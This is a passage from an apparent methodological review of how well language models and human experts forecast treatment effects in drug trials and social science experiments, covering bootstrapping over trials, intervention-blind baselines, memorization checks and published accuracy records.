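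Koyun asked language models for a 90% interval for the risk difference, and the best model's intervals contained only 70% of the reported differences. The wording of the question may explain part of this shortfall. The language models' intervals were 0.23 wide on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.07 if the forecasts were normal, and the trials' chance errors were typically about 0.07 too. If the model's intervals were for the true difference, they would have contained only about 76% of the reported differences even with perfect calibration. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that chance error could account for much of the apparent overconfidence.

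### Many outcomes from one trial are not many tests

A trial may report dozens of outcomes, and a forecaster's errors on them tend to be correlated. If the tablet group in the knee trial happens to include more patients who were about to recover anyway, its pain, stiffness and walking speed will all look better than they should. A forecaster who thinks the tablet works better than it does will also predict too much improvement on all three.

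Suppose 20 trials report 30 outcomes each, giving 600 questions, and the squared errors on any two outcomes from the same trial have a correlation of 0.5. The average squared error over all 600 is as precise as an average over 600/(1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 39 independent questions. A standard error computed as if the 600 questions were independent is too small by a factor of almost four.

Ordinary tests of language models have the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, and found that allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Treating a model's repeated answers to the same question as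 independent also understates the standard error, as *evalci* (2026) points out. Averaging the repeats reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the trial's chance error.

The remedy is to make the trial the unit of analysis:

1. For each trial, average the squared errors over its outcomes.
2. Average these figures over the trials, giving each trial equal weight.
3. Draw a new set of trials at random from the originals, with replacement. If there are 40 trials, draw 40, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
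4. Calculate the average for the new set, and repeat the draw a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

This procedure is a bootstrap over trials. Koyun uses it because several comparisons in one trial may share a placebo group. With a couple of dozen trials, the interval may be too narrow, since a small sample can easily lack the rare large errors that would widen it. Weighting trials equally in the second step keeps a trial with 200 outcomes from counting far more than one with five, and it can change the main result. In Vivalt's study, the mean squared error of GPT-6 Astra was 0.021 with papers weighted equally and 0.016 with questions weighted equally.

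If five papers report on the same experiment, or ten trials test nearly identical drugs, the evaluator should draw them together as a single unit.

### How many trials it takes to tell two forecasters apart

Two forecasters should face the same trials. If they forecast a and b and the trial reports y, the difference between their squared errors is

(a − y)² − (b − y)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2y)

The squared chance error cancels out. The remaining noise is multiplied by a − b, the difference between the two forecasts, so trials on which the forecasters agree add nothing to the difference in their scores. Miller recommends such paired comparisons for any two models that have answered the same questions.

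The sample-size formula for leakage tests applies here without its factor of 2, because each trial supplies a single difference. If the forecasters' average squared errors differ by Δ, and the difference varies between trials with a standard deviation of σ, the number of trials needed is

n = (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

Suppose two forecasters' errors in predicting the true effect are normally distributed with mean zero, have standard deviations of 0.10 SD and 0.12 SD, and have a correlation of 0.8. Their average squared errors are 0.0100 and 0.0144, so Δ is 0.0044. The table gives the approximate number of trials needed, with one outcome per trial.

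| Participants per group | Standard error of each trial | Trials needed if both forecast the same ones | Trials needed for each forecaster if they forecast different ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 100 | 250 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 120 | 360 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 180 | 810 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 440 | 4,400 |

Larger trials help, consistent with Hoga and Dimitriadis's proof that more precise estimates of the outcome make it easier to tell forecasters apart. But even if the trial results had no noise, the evaluator would need about 100 trials, because the size of each forecaster's misses varies by chance from one trial to the next. If the second forecaster's misses have a standard deviation of 0.11 instead of 0.12, the number of trials needed with 800 participants per group rises from about 120 to about 400. Real misses probably include more extreme values than a normal distribution does, which would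 raise all these trial counts. The 21 papers available for the newest model in Vivalt's study are enough to detect a large gap between forecasters, but not a gap of this size.

Comparing more models also increases the risk of a false alarm. Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be 54%. The software described in *evalci* compares every pair and adjusts for the total number of comparisons, including those an evaluator might not report.

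## Checking that the forecast depends on the treatment

A forecaster can score well on hundreds of trials without knowing anything about the treatments. In an invented example, two trials test drugs to prevent strokes and two test drugs for psoriasis, a skin disease. Few people in the stroke trials would have a stroke without treatment, so no drug can lower their risk by more than a few percentage points. Psoriasis rarely clears up without treatment, which leaves room for a large effect. One forecaster knows the disease and which outcome is measured but not the drug, and another also knows the drug.

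| Trial | Actual benefit (points) | Forecast without knowing the drug | Forecast knowing the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, drug A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stroke, drug B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Psoriasis, drug C | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Psoriasis, drug D | 60 | 50 | 55 |

Predicting the average benefit of 25.5 points every time gives a mean squared error of about 651. The forecaster who does not know the drugs has an error of 50.5, which gives a skill of 1 − 50.5/651 = 0.92. Yet this forecaster could not help a psoriasis patient choose between C and D. The forecaster who does know the drugs has an error of 13 and a skill of 0.98, which looks only slightly better. If the baseline is the forecaster who does not know the drugs, instead of the average, the forecaster who does has a skill of 1 − 13/50.5 = 0.74.

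Real trials show the same pattern. Koyun trained statistical models on results from ClinicalTrials.gov and gave them different parts of each trial's description. Basic design details, such as the phase and the type of sponsor, gave a skill of 0.07 relative to the mean of past effects. Adding the disease and the outcome raised it to 0.20, while adding the treatment instead gave 0.06. The type of comparison can also help prediction, because a placebo is easier to beat than an established treatment. Group sizes made no detectable difference in this test, though they might help because researchers enrol more people when they expect a small effect.

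Forecasts that ignore the treatment still have uses. Some companies predict how patients in the comparison group will fare and use the predictions to make a trial's estimate more precise. Because these predictions ignore the treatment, they avoid biasing the estimate, but their accuracy is not evidence of causal knowledge.

### Choosing a baseline

The table lists five possible reference forecasts, or baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest, as they would apply to the knee-tablet trial.

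| Baseline | Forecast for the knee tablet | Information it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero effect | No difference in pain | None |
| Mean of past effects | The average effect in all earlier trials | How well tested treatments usually do |
| Similar trials | The average effect of other painkillers on arthritis | The disease and the type of drug |
| Human experts | The average forecast of a group of rheumatologists | Whatever specialists know, including about the drug |
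| Intervention-blind | The AI system's own forecast with the tablet's identity hidden | Everything the system can infer from the rest of the plan |

An AI system can beat any of the first four baselines by reading a trial's plan better. For example, it might infer from the entry criteria that the selected patients rarely improve on a placebo. The intervention-blind baseline reads the plan as well as the system under test does, so any advantage the system has over it must come from the information about the treatment.

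The hardest baseline to beat can differ from one test to another. Koyun tested forecasts based on earlier tr results on 246 comparisons involving drugs that had appeared in earlier trials. Forecasts based on the average result of those trials had a squared error 69% higher than forecasts from a model that was not given the drug's identity. The earlier trials may often have tested the drug in other diseases or measured other outcomes. Using their results only to adjust that model's forecasts did not help either. In CT Open's contest, by contrast, simple statistical methods trained on past trials came close to the language models. An evaluator should therefore report several baselines.

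### How well medical experts forecast trials

The people running a trial know its treatment better than almost anyone. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, emailed the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials and asked how likely the main outcome was to significantly favour the new treatment. 740 leaders replied, and 104 of their trials had results by the time of the analysis. The leaders gave an average probability of 59.6%, but only 43.3% of the trials succeeded. Their Brier score was 0.25, the same as always answering 50% and about the same as giving every trial the historical success rate of about 48%.

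The trial leaders did have some ability to tell which trials would succeed. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the successful one had a 76% chance of having the higher forecast. The main problem was optimism, since forecasts were too high by an average of 16.3 percentage points. Lowering every forecast by that amount would reduce the Brier score by 0.163² ≈ 0.027, to about 0.22. An evaluator can calculate this correction only after the results are in, but a forecaster with a record of past trials could estimate it in advance. The leaders were even more optimistic about schedules. On average they gave their trials a 72% chance of finishing on time, and 13% did.

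Outside specialists have done somewhat better. *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* describes an experiment in which 148 cancer experts made 1,217 forecasts for 25 trials. Half of the experts received a short training course, but it made no significant difference. Their Brier scores were 0.21 with training and 0.22 without, both significantly better than 0.25. That advantage could partly come from knowing how often cancer trials succeed. If 30% of the trials had succeeded, for example, answering 30% every time would have scored 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. But the experts also ranked a successful trial above an unsuccessful one 70% to 73% of the time, which they could not have done by giving every trial the same forecast.

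Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, asked neurologists to forecast three trials, one each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). They compared the accuracy of the averaged forecasts with that of a noncommittal algorithm. Koyun cites this study as evidence that expert forecasts are only modestly accurate, though three trials are too few to show much about experts in general.

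The neurologists forecast the outcomes in the treatment and placebo groups separately, which helps show what a forecaster got wrong. Suppose they expect 30% of treated patients and 20% of placebo patients to improve, and the results are 40% and 30%. Both forecasts are 10 points too low, but the predicted effect of 10 points is exactly right. If 30% of patients improve in both groups instead, the forecast for the treated group is correct, but the neurologists have overestimated the drug's effect by 10 points.

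These studies used different trials from Koyun's, and the two larger studies scored answers to yes-or-no questions. These studies do not show whether experts would beat an AI system that knows everything about a trial except the treatment.

### Hiding the treatment from the model

Koyun built the intervention-blind test from completed phase 2 and phase 3 trials. Within each trial, Koyun paired each treatment group with the largest group that received a placebo or no treatment. If there was no such group, Koyun used the largest group on another active treatment. Each group had at least 20 participants, and each trial supplied at most three pairs. The final set contains 9,996 pairs from 7,207 trials, and about three quarters of them compare a treatment with a placebo or no treatment.

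In the first audit, 76 of 100 pairs passed, and Koyun later judged five of the other 24 to be valid. Some of the faulty pairs compared two doses of the same drug. Others combined groups from different stages of a trial, or included a treatment group mislabeled as a placebo group because its members also took dummy pills. After Koyun added rules to catch these errors, 96 of a fresh sample of 100 were valid.

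The corrections also reduced the best language model's gain from seeing the treatment, from 0.39 to 0.27 on the measure defined below, when prompts included the posted record. The model had gained most on the pairs that Koyun removed. When both groups take the same drug, the treatment description mainly gives the dose, and the group descriptions posted with the results often reveal the outcome.

The test requires two forecasts for each comparison. For one, the model sees the whole plan. For the other, it sees the disease, entry criteria, outcome and type of comparison, but a marker replaces the name and description of the treatment. Koyun also deletes words that identify the treatment from the rest of the text. A statistical model needs two versions, trained on the same trials with and without the treatment information. Then

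interventional skill = 1 − (mean squared error with treatment shown / mean squared error with treatment hidden)

A value of zero means the treatment information did not improve the forecasts, and a negative value means it made them worse. The idea comes from tests of language and vision models. Researchers found, for instance, that a model could often answer questions about pictures it had not been shown, because some answers are much more common than others.

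Koyun tested four systems on 878 comparisons of yes-or-no outcomes from 655 trials that posted results in 2023 or later. One was a simulator trained on earlier registry results using gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. The other three were language models that read only the registered protocol: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. The first two columns of figures give skill relative to the mean of past effects.

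| System | Skill, treatment hidden | Skill, treatment shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry-trained simulator | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

All four systems beat the baseline, which is the mean of past effects. Sonnet 5 removes 46% of the baseline's error without knowing the treatment, about four fifths of what it removes with full information, so an ordinary leaderboard would overstate how well it predicts treatment effects. With full information, its error falls from 0.538 of the baseline's to 0.430, which gives an interventional skill of 1 − 0.430/0.538 = 0.20. Chance error in the trials limits its highest possible score to about 0.82.

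The registry-trained simulator did better without the treatment information. This seems to be mostly because this version encoded the descriptions of the treatment and the outcome in the same limited set of numbers, which left too little room for both. Encoding them separately gave values between −0.05 and 0, so Koyun concludes only that the simulator had no detectable interventional skill. It did even worse on drugs that had appeared in its training data, with a score of −0.23. The registry records which drugs researchers tested and what happened, but contains little about how the drugs work. Language models were also trained on pharmacology and published studies of related drugs, which Koyun suggests is the source of their skill.

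Sonnet 5's results differed widely between diseases. In trials of immune and inflammatory diseases, its forecasts had a skill of 0.08 with the treatment hidden and 0.40 with it shown. For infectious diseases, the figures were 0.56 and 0.67. Measured by interventional skill, the model gained more from knowing the treatment in immune diseases (0.35 against 0.26), though both estimates have wide intervals. An evaluator who looked only at the scores with the treatment shown would think it understood treatments for infections better.

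### Swapping, replacing and guessing the treatment

A model might use the treatment information without treating it as the cause of the difference between groups. Koyun checked this by swapping the descriptions of the treatment and comparison groups. If a model first forecast that the drug raises recovery by 10 points, its forecast after the swap should be −10 points. Sonnet 5 reversed the sign in 86% of the 742 comparisons where its original forecast was not close to zero. The registry-trained simulator did so in only 7%, because its method relies mostly on word counts that depend little on which group the words describe.

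In another test, Koyun replaced the treatment with an unrelated drug. The replacement was the allergy medicine loratadine in trials of heart and metabolic diseases, and the cholesterol drug ezetimibe in all others. Sonnet 5's squared error was 87% higher than when the treatment was hidden, so its forecasts depended on the particular drug. But in trials against a placebo or no treatment, the average size of its predicted effects fell only from 18.6 to 11.3 points, which is still implausibly large for drugs chosen to be irrelevant. Koyun had specified in advance that the effects should shrink to less than half their original size, and on the chosen measure they shrank to 59%. The forecasts may reflect an assumption that researchers would not test a drug unless it worked, or they may still reflect clues about the original treatment.

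Such clues also affect the intervention-blind baseline. A trial that enrols patients with ulcerative colitis who have never taken a biologic drug is probably testing an advanced treatment for colitis. Koyun asked Haiku 4.5 to guess the hidden treatment, and it named the right class of drug 45% of the time and the exact drug 21% of the time. When Koyun compared the guesses with treatments from randomly chosen trials, the class matched about 2% of the time.

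This is why Koyun calls interventional skill a lower bound. Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing about the treatment has a squared error of 100. Guessing the drug class from the entry criteria reduces the error to 80, and learning the exact drug reduces it to 64. Interventional skill is 1 − 64/80 = 0.20, but information about the treatment has reduced the error by 1 − 64/100 = 0.36 in total. Interventional skill is smaller because its baseline already includes the guess about the drug class.

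However, a drug's name may prompt the model to recall the trial's published result, which would raise interventional skill even if the model had no ability to predict. A prompt full of "withheld" markers might also make the blind forecasts worse than the missing information alone would. The measure is therefore a lower bound on how much the treatment information improves the forecast, including any improvement from leakage.

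Trials completed and reported after a model's training cutoff would show whether its skill depends on memorized results, but none of the test comparisons is late enough for Sonnet 5, whose cutoff is January 2026. For Llama 3.1, 217 comparisons from 152 trials are late enough. Its interventional skill was 0.01 on those, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12, and 0.10 on the rest. The difference could be due to memorization or chance. By the sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting a skill of 0.08 would require about 600 trials. Sonnet 5's skill of 0.20 may therefore include an unknown amount of recall.

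Knowing the treatment also barely improved the coverage of Sonnet 5's 90% intervals, which was 70% with the treatment shown and 69% with it hidden. The prompt asked for a range for the observed difference but omitted the number of participants, so the model had to estimate the chance error without knowing the sample size. Adding the group sizes and other posted details to the prompt raised coverage only to 74%. The width of the intervals was still informative, since the forecasts missed by an average of 3.9 points on the quarter of comparisons with the narrowest intervals, compared with 9.8 points overall.

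Even if leakage contributed nothing, positive interventional skill would not show that a model's forecasts depend on how a drug works. A model could learn that antibodies usually do well in psoriasis and recognize them by names ending in "-mab". It would forecast many trials correctly but make the same forecast for an antibody whose target is irrelevant to the disease. Koyun describes interventional skill as necessary but not sufficient for predicting treatment effects. Trials of drugs from the same class with different targets would be a harder test, because a model that relied on the class average would make the same forecast for all of them.

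### Five correct forecasts out of six

*AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026), a Reuters report from October, describes BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up that simulates trials on virtual patients. In July the company gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent drug trials before the results were known. Five of the first six forecasts were correct.

| Treatment | BioinvestGPT's forecast | Correct? |
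|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran, for a muscular dystrophy | Insignificant benefit | Yes |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Yes |
| Wainua, for heart disease | Weak benefit | Yes |
| Ziltivekimab, for heart disease | Failure | Yes |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Yes |
| Pelacarsen, to prevent heart attacks and strokes | Success | No |

Six coin tosses have 64 equally likely outcomes, of which six give exactly five correct answers and one gives six. Guessing by coin toss would therefore do at least this well 7/64, or about 11%, of the time.

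A coin flip is also a weak baseline. A forecaster who always predicted disappointment would have got four of the six trials right, if Wainua's weak benefit counts as a disappointment. A forecaster with a 70% chance of getting each trial right, perhaps from knowing the disease and the results of earlier trials, would have a 42% chance of getting at least five of the six right. The del-desiran forecast is harder to explain this way. Novartis's chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year, and the company's shares fell 11% when the trial failed, so BioinvestGPT had forecast a result that investors did not expect.

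BioinvestGPT supplied the six forecasts, and a company can pick trials on which it feels confident, so its record on them may be a poor guide to its accuracy on other trials. Journalists are also more likely to write about a company with a good record. If ten start-ups each made six forecasts by tossing a coin, there would be a 69% chance that at least one got five or more right.

BioinvestGPT had also predicted that Biogen's drug litifilimab would fail in two phase 3 trials in systemic lupus, the most common form of the disease. On 3 December, Biogen announced that both had missed their main goals. Together they had enrolled more than 1,100 people, as Bell (2026) reported in *Biogen's closely watched lupus drug delivers mixed results in late-stage trials*. Counting the trials separately makes the record seven out of eight, and coin flips would do at least that well 3.5% of the time. But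 both trials tested the same drug in the same disease, so it is safer to count them as one. That makes the record six out of seven, which coin flips would match or beat 6.3% of the time.

A forecaster might have predicted the lupus trial results correctly without knowing anything about litifilimab. In October, before the results, a Biogen executive told Beasley that only two biologic drugs had been approved for lupus, so AI systems relying on historical data might tend to predict failure. Biogen also reported that patients on placebo improved more than those in its earlier phase 2 study. Improvement on placebo depends on the patients and the outcome measure rather than the drug.

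BioinvestGPT's platform needs a model of the drug to run a simulation, so hiding the drug may be impossible, but the company could simulate other drugs in its place. If the platform predicts failure in lupus for every drug, the correct forecast reflects knowledge of the disease. Litifilimab succeeded in its third phase 3 trial, which tested it against a form of lupus that affects the skin. A recorded forecast of both that success and the failure in systemic lupus would have been stronger evidence than the forecast of failure alone.

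The correct forecasts are also weak evidence that the simulations represent the biology properly. BioinvestGPT said that it "got the mechanism wrong" in its failed forecast for pelacarsen by ignoring inherited differences in the size of the particle that the drug targets. It looked for that mistake after the forecast failed, so a similar mistake behind one of the correct forecasts could easily go unnoticed.

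Puls Biznesu's *Kasandryczne prognozy dla AstraZeneki i Novo Nordisku. AI przewiduje niepowodzenie badań* (2026), a Polish newspaper's reprint of a Swedish article, reports the company's claim that more than 90% of its simulations have been right. That figure is hard to judge without a full list of the simulations and the dates of the forecasts. The article also describes a better test, in which the company forecasts ten forthcoming trials at seven Nordic drug companies. Guessing by coin flip would get at least eight of the ten right 5.5% of the time and at least nine right 1.1% of the time. Even ten correct forecasts would not show how many the company could have got right without knowing the drug.

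## The record so far in economics and social science experiments

Language models have a much longer record in economics and social science than BioinvestGPT has in medicine. Researchers have graded their forecasts against hundreds of measured effects, for treatments such as tutoring software, newspaper subscriptions and savings schemes. Most of the forecasts have been fairly good, but it is less clear why. The models may have learned a lot about how people respond to messages, incentives and lessons. Or perhaps most experiments have small effects that follow simple patterns, so a forecaster can do well without knowing much about any particular treatment.

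### How 14,103 questions became 1,459

The most recent large test is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (version of 20 November 2026). Vivalt searched the American Economic Association's trial registry and the Open Science Framework, another public registry, for studies whose findings first became public in 2026. Of 100 candidates, 39 papers had detailed enough plans and no sign that their findings had been disclosed earlier. Their subjects include AI tutoring in schools, discrimination in nursing-home admissions and property tax appeals.

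All but two of the 39 studies use random assignment. The exceptions, on school phone bans and a rule against buying sugary drinks with food benefits, compare changes over time between groups with and without the policy. Their estimates may therefore contain biases that random assignment would have removed, so a forecaster could lose marks for predicting the true effect.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions from the plans, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. The 39 plans produced an average of about 360 questions each because the questions covered secondary outcomes, subgroups and several time points as well as the main results.

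| Requirement | Questions left |
|---|---|
| The plan describes the treatment, population, outcome and scale | 14,103 |
| The paper reports a matching result | 5,307 |
| The result converts to standard deviations | 3,171 |
| The result is a treatment effect, not a check on the groups' starting characteristics | 3,068 |
| Neither of two assessments finds a real mismatch, and the match scores at least 60 out of 100 | 1,519 |
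| The question is not about how the effect changes along a continuous scale, such as income | 1,459 |

The 1,459 questions come from 36 papers. About nine in ten of the original questions were dropped, so the grades apply only to outcomes that researchers planned clearly and then reported in much the same form.

Vivalt screened for leakage in three steps. The first was to establish when each paper first appeared. Vivalt then searched companion papers, seminar abstracts, slides, CVs and news coverage for individual results, and excluded the whole paper if even one had been disclosed. One experiment was excluded because a preprint had already covered one of its treatment arms, and another because an author had described similar findings in the media, though the remark may have concerned a different programme. Finally, the models had to flag any result they recalled.

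Each model received the plan, the questions and the reporting instructions, but could not search the web or run code when forecasting. Vivalt also tried prompting the models to start from similar studies or to consider several scenarios, but neither prompt consistently improved accuracy.

### Errors on papers released since May

GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff is the end of April 2026, which leaves 862 questions from 21 papers. The table compares all six models on those papers, with each paper weighted equally. The last column covers the 538 questions that have a standard error, which come from 19 papers, and subtracts the chance error in the experiments.

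| Forecast | Training or knowledge cutoff | Mean squared error | Noise-adjusted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Mean of the other papers | | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
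| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

Astra's squared error is 47% lower than that of always predicting zero and 39% lower than that of predicting the other papers' mean. After the noise adjustment, these reductions rise to 62% and 55%. On the questions with standard errors, Astra's raw error is 0.0236, and nearly 40% of it comes from chance in the experiments. The other papers' mean has a slight advantage as a benchmark because it uses results that nobody could have known when the forecasts were due.

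The older models' accuracy is some of the best evidence that memorized results can't explain much of the models' lead. Opus 4.6's training data ends in August 2025, at least eight months before any of these papers appeared, yet its error is only 6% higher than Astra's. Even GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in 2024, beats both benchmarks.

The table is weak evidence about which of the five newer models is best. When Vivalt repeated identical requests on a slightly larger set of papers, Fable 5's error fell from 0.0323 to 0.0296. That change is larger than the gap between any two of the five models in the table.

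Astra's advantage over always predicting zero also depends on the weighting. It is 47% when every paper counts equally and 36% when every question does. Two papers, one on Brazilian newspaper subscriptions and one on nursing-home admissions, supply 594 of the 862 questions, while four others supply one each. Weighting papers equally therefore gives a single question about electricity use as much weight as 319 questions about Brazilian news readers.

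The plans for both large papers also described pilot findings. The nursing-home plan, for example, gave racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in three kinds of response. A model could have based its forecasts on these figures without knowing anything about nursing homes. Excluding the three papers with pilot findings leaves only 251 questions, but Astra's error on them is still about 48% lower than the error from predicting zero.

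The forecasts were also about the right size. The slopes for the three newest models were 0.86 to 0.90, so when one forecast was 0.10 SD higher than another, the result was on average about 0.09 SD higher. Each model's 80% intervals were tested on all the papers it was eligible for. For five of the six models, the intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of results. GPT-5.1's contained 65.3%, the only figure significantly different from 80%. Results with wider intervals also tended to have larger errors, so the width gave some indication of which effects were hard to predict.

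This is better coverage than Koyun found in drug trials, perhaps partly because registered plans often give the intended sample size, which Koyun's main prompt left out.

A funder could use the intervals to look for treatments that might work exceptionally well. Ranking the effects by the 90th percentile of the forecast instead of its mean would replace between 21% and 40% of the effects in the top tenth. However, a high 90th percentile may only mean that the experiment is small and its result will be noisy.

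Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to predict. Among studies from the same kind of source, longer plans tended to go with smaller errors. Writing fuller plans might improve forecasts, or the studies people describe at length may be more predictable. The sample is also small for broader comparisons. Astra's error was lower than that of averages of earlier studies in Vivalt's 2020 dataset, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for effect size (p = 0.12).

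### GPT-4 and 70 survey experiments

Ashokkumar and colleagues tested a much older model, GPT-4, on more experiments. They used it to simulate participants' answers in an archive of 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects.

The forecasts correlated strongly with the measured effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of 476 effects. The correlation stayed high for studies not yet published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of it. Prominent open-weight models also did well.

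GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. The effects it predicted were around twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. So despite the high correlation, its raw forecasts were little better than predicting no effect.

The same team also tried GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, trials that test many interventions at once. Across 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

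Predicting results within a megastudy is harder than predicting them across separate experiments because the interventions in a megastudy usually share a population and an outcome. Across separate experiments, a forecaster can get a high correlation by knowing that some outcomes are easier to change than others. For example, telling people the unemployment rate will change their estimate of it far more than it changes their vote. That knowledge doesn't help a forecaster choose among 20 messages that all aim to raise vaccination rates.

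The noise ceiling is also likely to be lower within a megastudy, where the true effects may be close together. Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 0.03 SD. If true effects vary between experiments with a standard deviation of 0.10 SD, a perfect forecaster's predictions would have a correlation of about 0.96 with the estimates. If they vary by only 0.03 SD within a megastudy, the correlation would be 0.71. The lower correlations are therefore partly to be expected, and do not by themselves show that GPT-4 was worse at predicting the interventions' true effects.

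GPT-4 is more than three years old, so these results are weak evidence about current models. An up-to-date test would have GPT-4 and a current model predict the results of the same new megastudies, using only results released after the newer model's training cutoff.

### How people do at the same task

The largest record of human forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask people to predict their findings before releasing them. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results.

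People overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive. Both can be true because averaging removes nearly all of the forecasters' independent errors but doesn't reduce a bias they share. Suppose an effect is 0.10 SD, and 50 forecasters share a tendency to guess 0.10 SD too high. Each also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.20. The expected squared error is 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.050 for one person's forecast and 0.10² + 0.20²/50 ≈ 0.011 for the average of all 50.

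Shrinking the average forecast towards a realistic value corrects for shared optimism. DellaVigna and Vivalt combine this shrinkage with extra weight for people who have been accurate before. People who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others, and DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a group of "superforecasters". Researchers can use the improved forecasts to decide how many participants an experiment needs. Larger effects can be detected with fewer participants, so an optimistic forecast leads researchers to recruit too few.

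Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but specialists in a field were no more accurate at predicting its results. People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate. By contrast, the language models in Vivalt's study gave wider intervals for the results they predicted less well, although interval width and a general statement of confidence are different measures.

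*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists' predictions were consistently no better than those of simple heuristics and models, and often worse. The scientists also overestimated how well behavioural interventions work. If the same is true of the experts in the megastudies, whose accuracy GPT-4 matched, a simple rule might have predicted the results better than they did.

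Vivalt's 2026 test had no human forecasters on the same questions, so it cannot show whether AI or humans predict better. Ashokkumar and colleagues did compare the two directly, and Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. Combining forecasts can help even when both sources are equally accurate. If each has a squared error of 0.010 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the two forecasts has a squared error of 0.0075. For a policymaker with access to both, the combination matters more than which source is more accurate alone.

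### Published field experiments

Testing models on published experiments gives a much larger sample, but makes leakage hard to rule out. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used 276 field experiments published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024. Claude 3 Opus extracted each experiment's design and conclusions. For each conclusion, it also wrote a version with the direction reversed and one stating that there was no relationship. OpenAI's models then had to choose the true conclusion from the three.

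GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when it reasoned step by step, compared with 33% for random guessing. Always choosing the direction the researchers hoped for would be a better baseline, and could score well above 33%.

Chen and colleagues checked for memorization by measuring accuracy on papers from 2024, after GPT-4o's stated training cutoff of October 2023. Accuracy was higher for those papers than for papers from any other year. But economists commonly circulate working papers long before a journal publishes them, so the training data could have included many of the 2024 results. The check would be much more convincing if it used the date of the first working paper, as Vivalt did.

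Repeating the questions did little to reveal mistakes, because the models often gave the same wrong answer again. Each model answered every question 20 times. The correct answer came up almost every time for 71% of the conclusions and almost never for 18%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that complex social issues, such as ethnicity and ethical dilemmas, cause some of these failures, but the evidence is weak. In the best-performing setup, the topic and tone of the conclusions together explained only 1.7% of the variation in accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant overall.

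A manual check of the extracted conclusions removed 377 of the 1,638 (23%) because they were incomprehensible or did not appear in the papers. The remaining 1,261 can only test whether predictions get the direction of an effect right, because Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from any conclusion that gave an exact effect.

### Training a model on past experiments

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on individual answers from past experiments instead of relying on what a general-purpose model had already learned. Their dataset contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 American studies. They trained on 170 studies and held out the other 40 for testing.

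Each model was scored by the Wasserstein distance between its simulated answers and the real answers in each condition. This is the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, training reduced the distance for Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, from 0.205 to 0.151 on the unseen studies. GPT-4o scored 0.174. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B did no better than an uninformed guess that spread answers evenly over the scale, which scored 0.203. Resampling the real answers gave a distance of 0.125, which is roughly the best anyone could expect.

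The reduction is 26%, although the abstract of the conference version gives 36%. Training slightly lowered the model's accuracy at predicting individual answers, from 72.9% to 69.5%. To reproduce the real spread of opinion, the trained model must assign unusual answers to some people, and it often assigns them to the wrong people.

A model can give realistic answers and still get the treatment effect wrong, as in Li and Ji's climate experiment. Suppose human answers average 0.50 in the comparison group and 0.53 in the treatment group, and two models reproduce the shape of the distributions but not their position.

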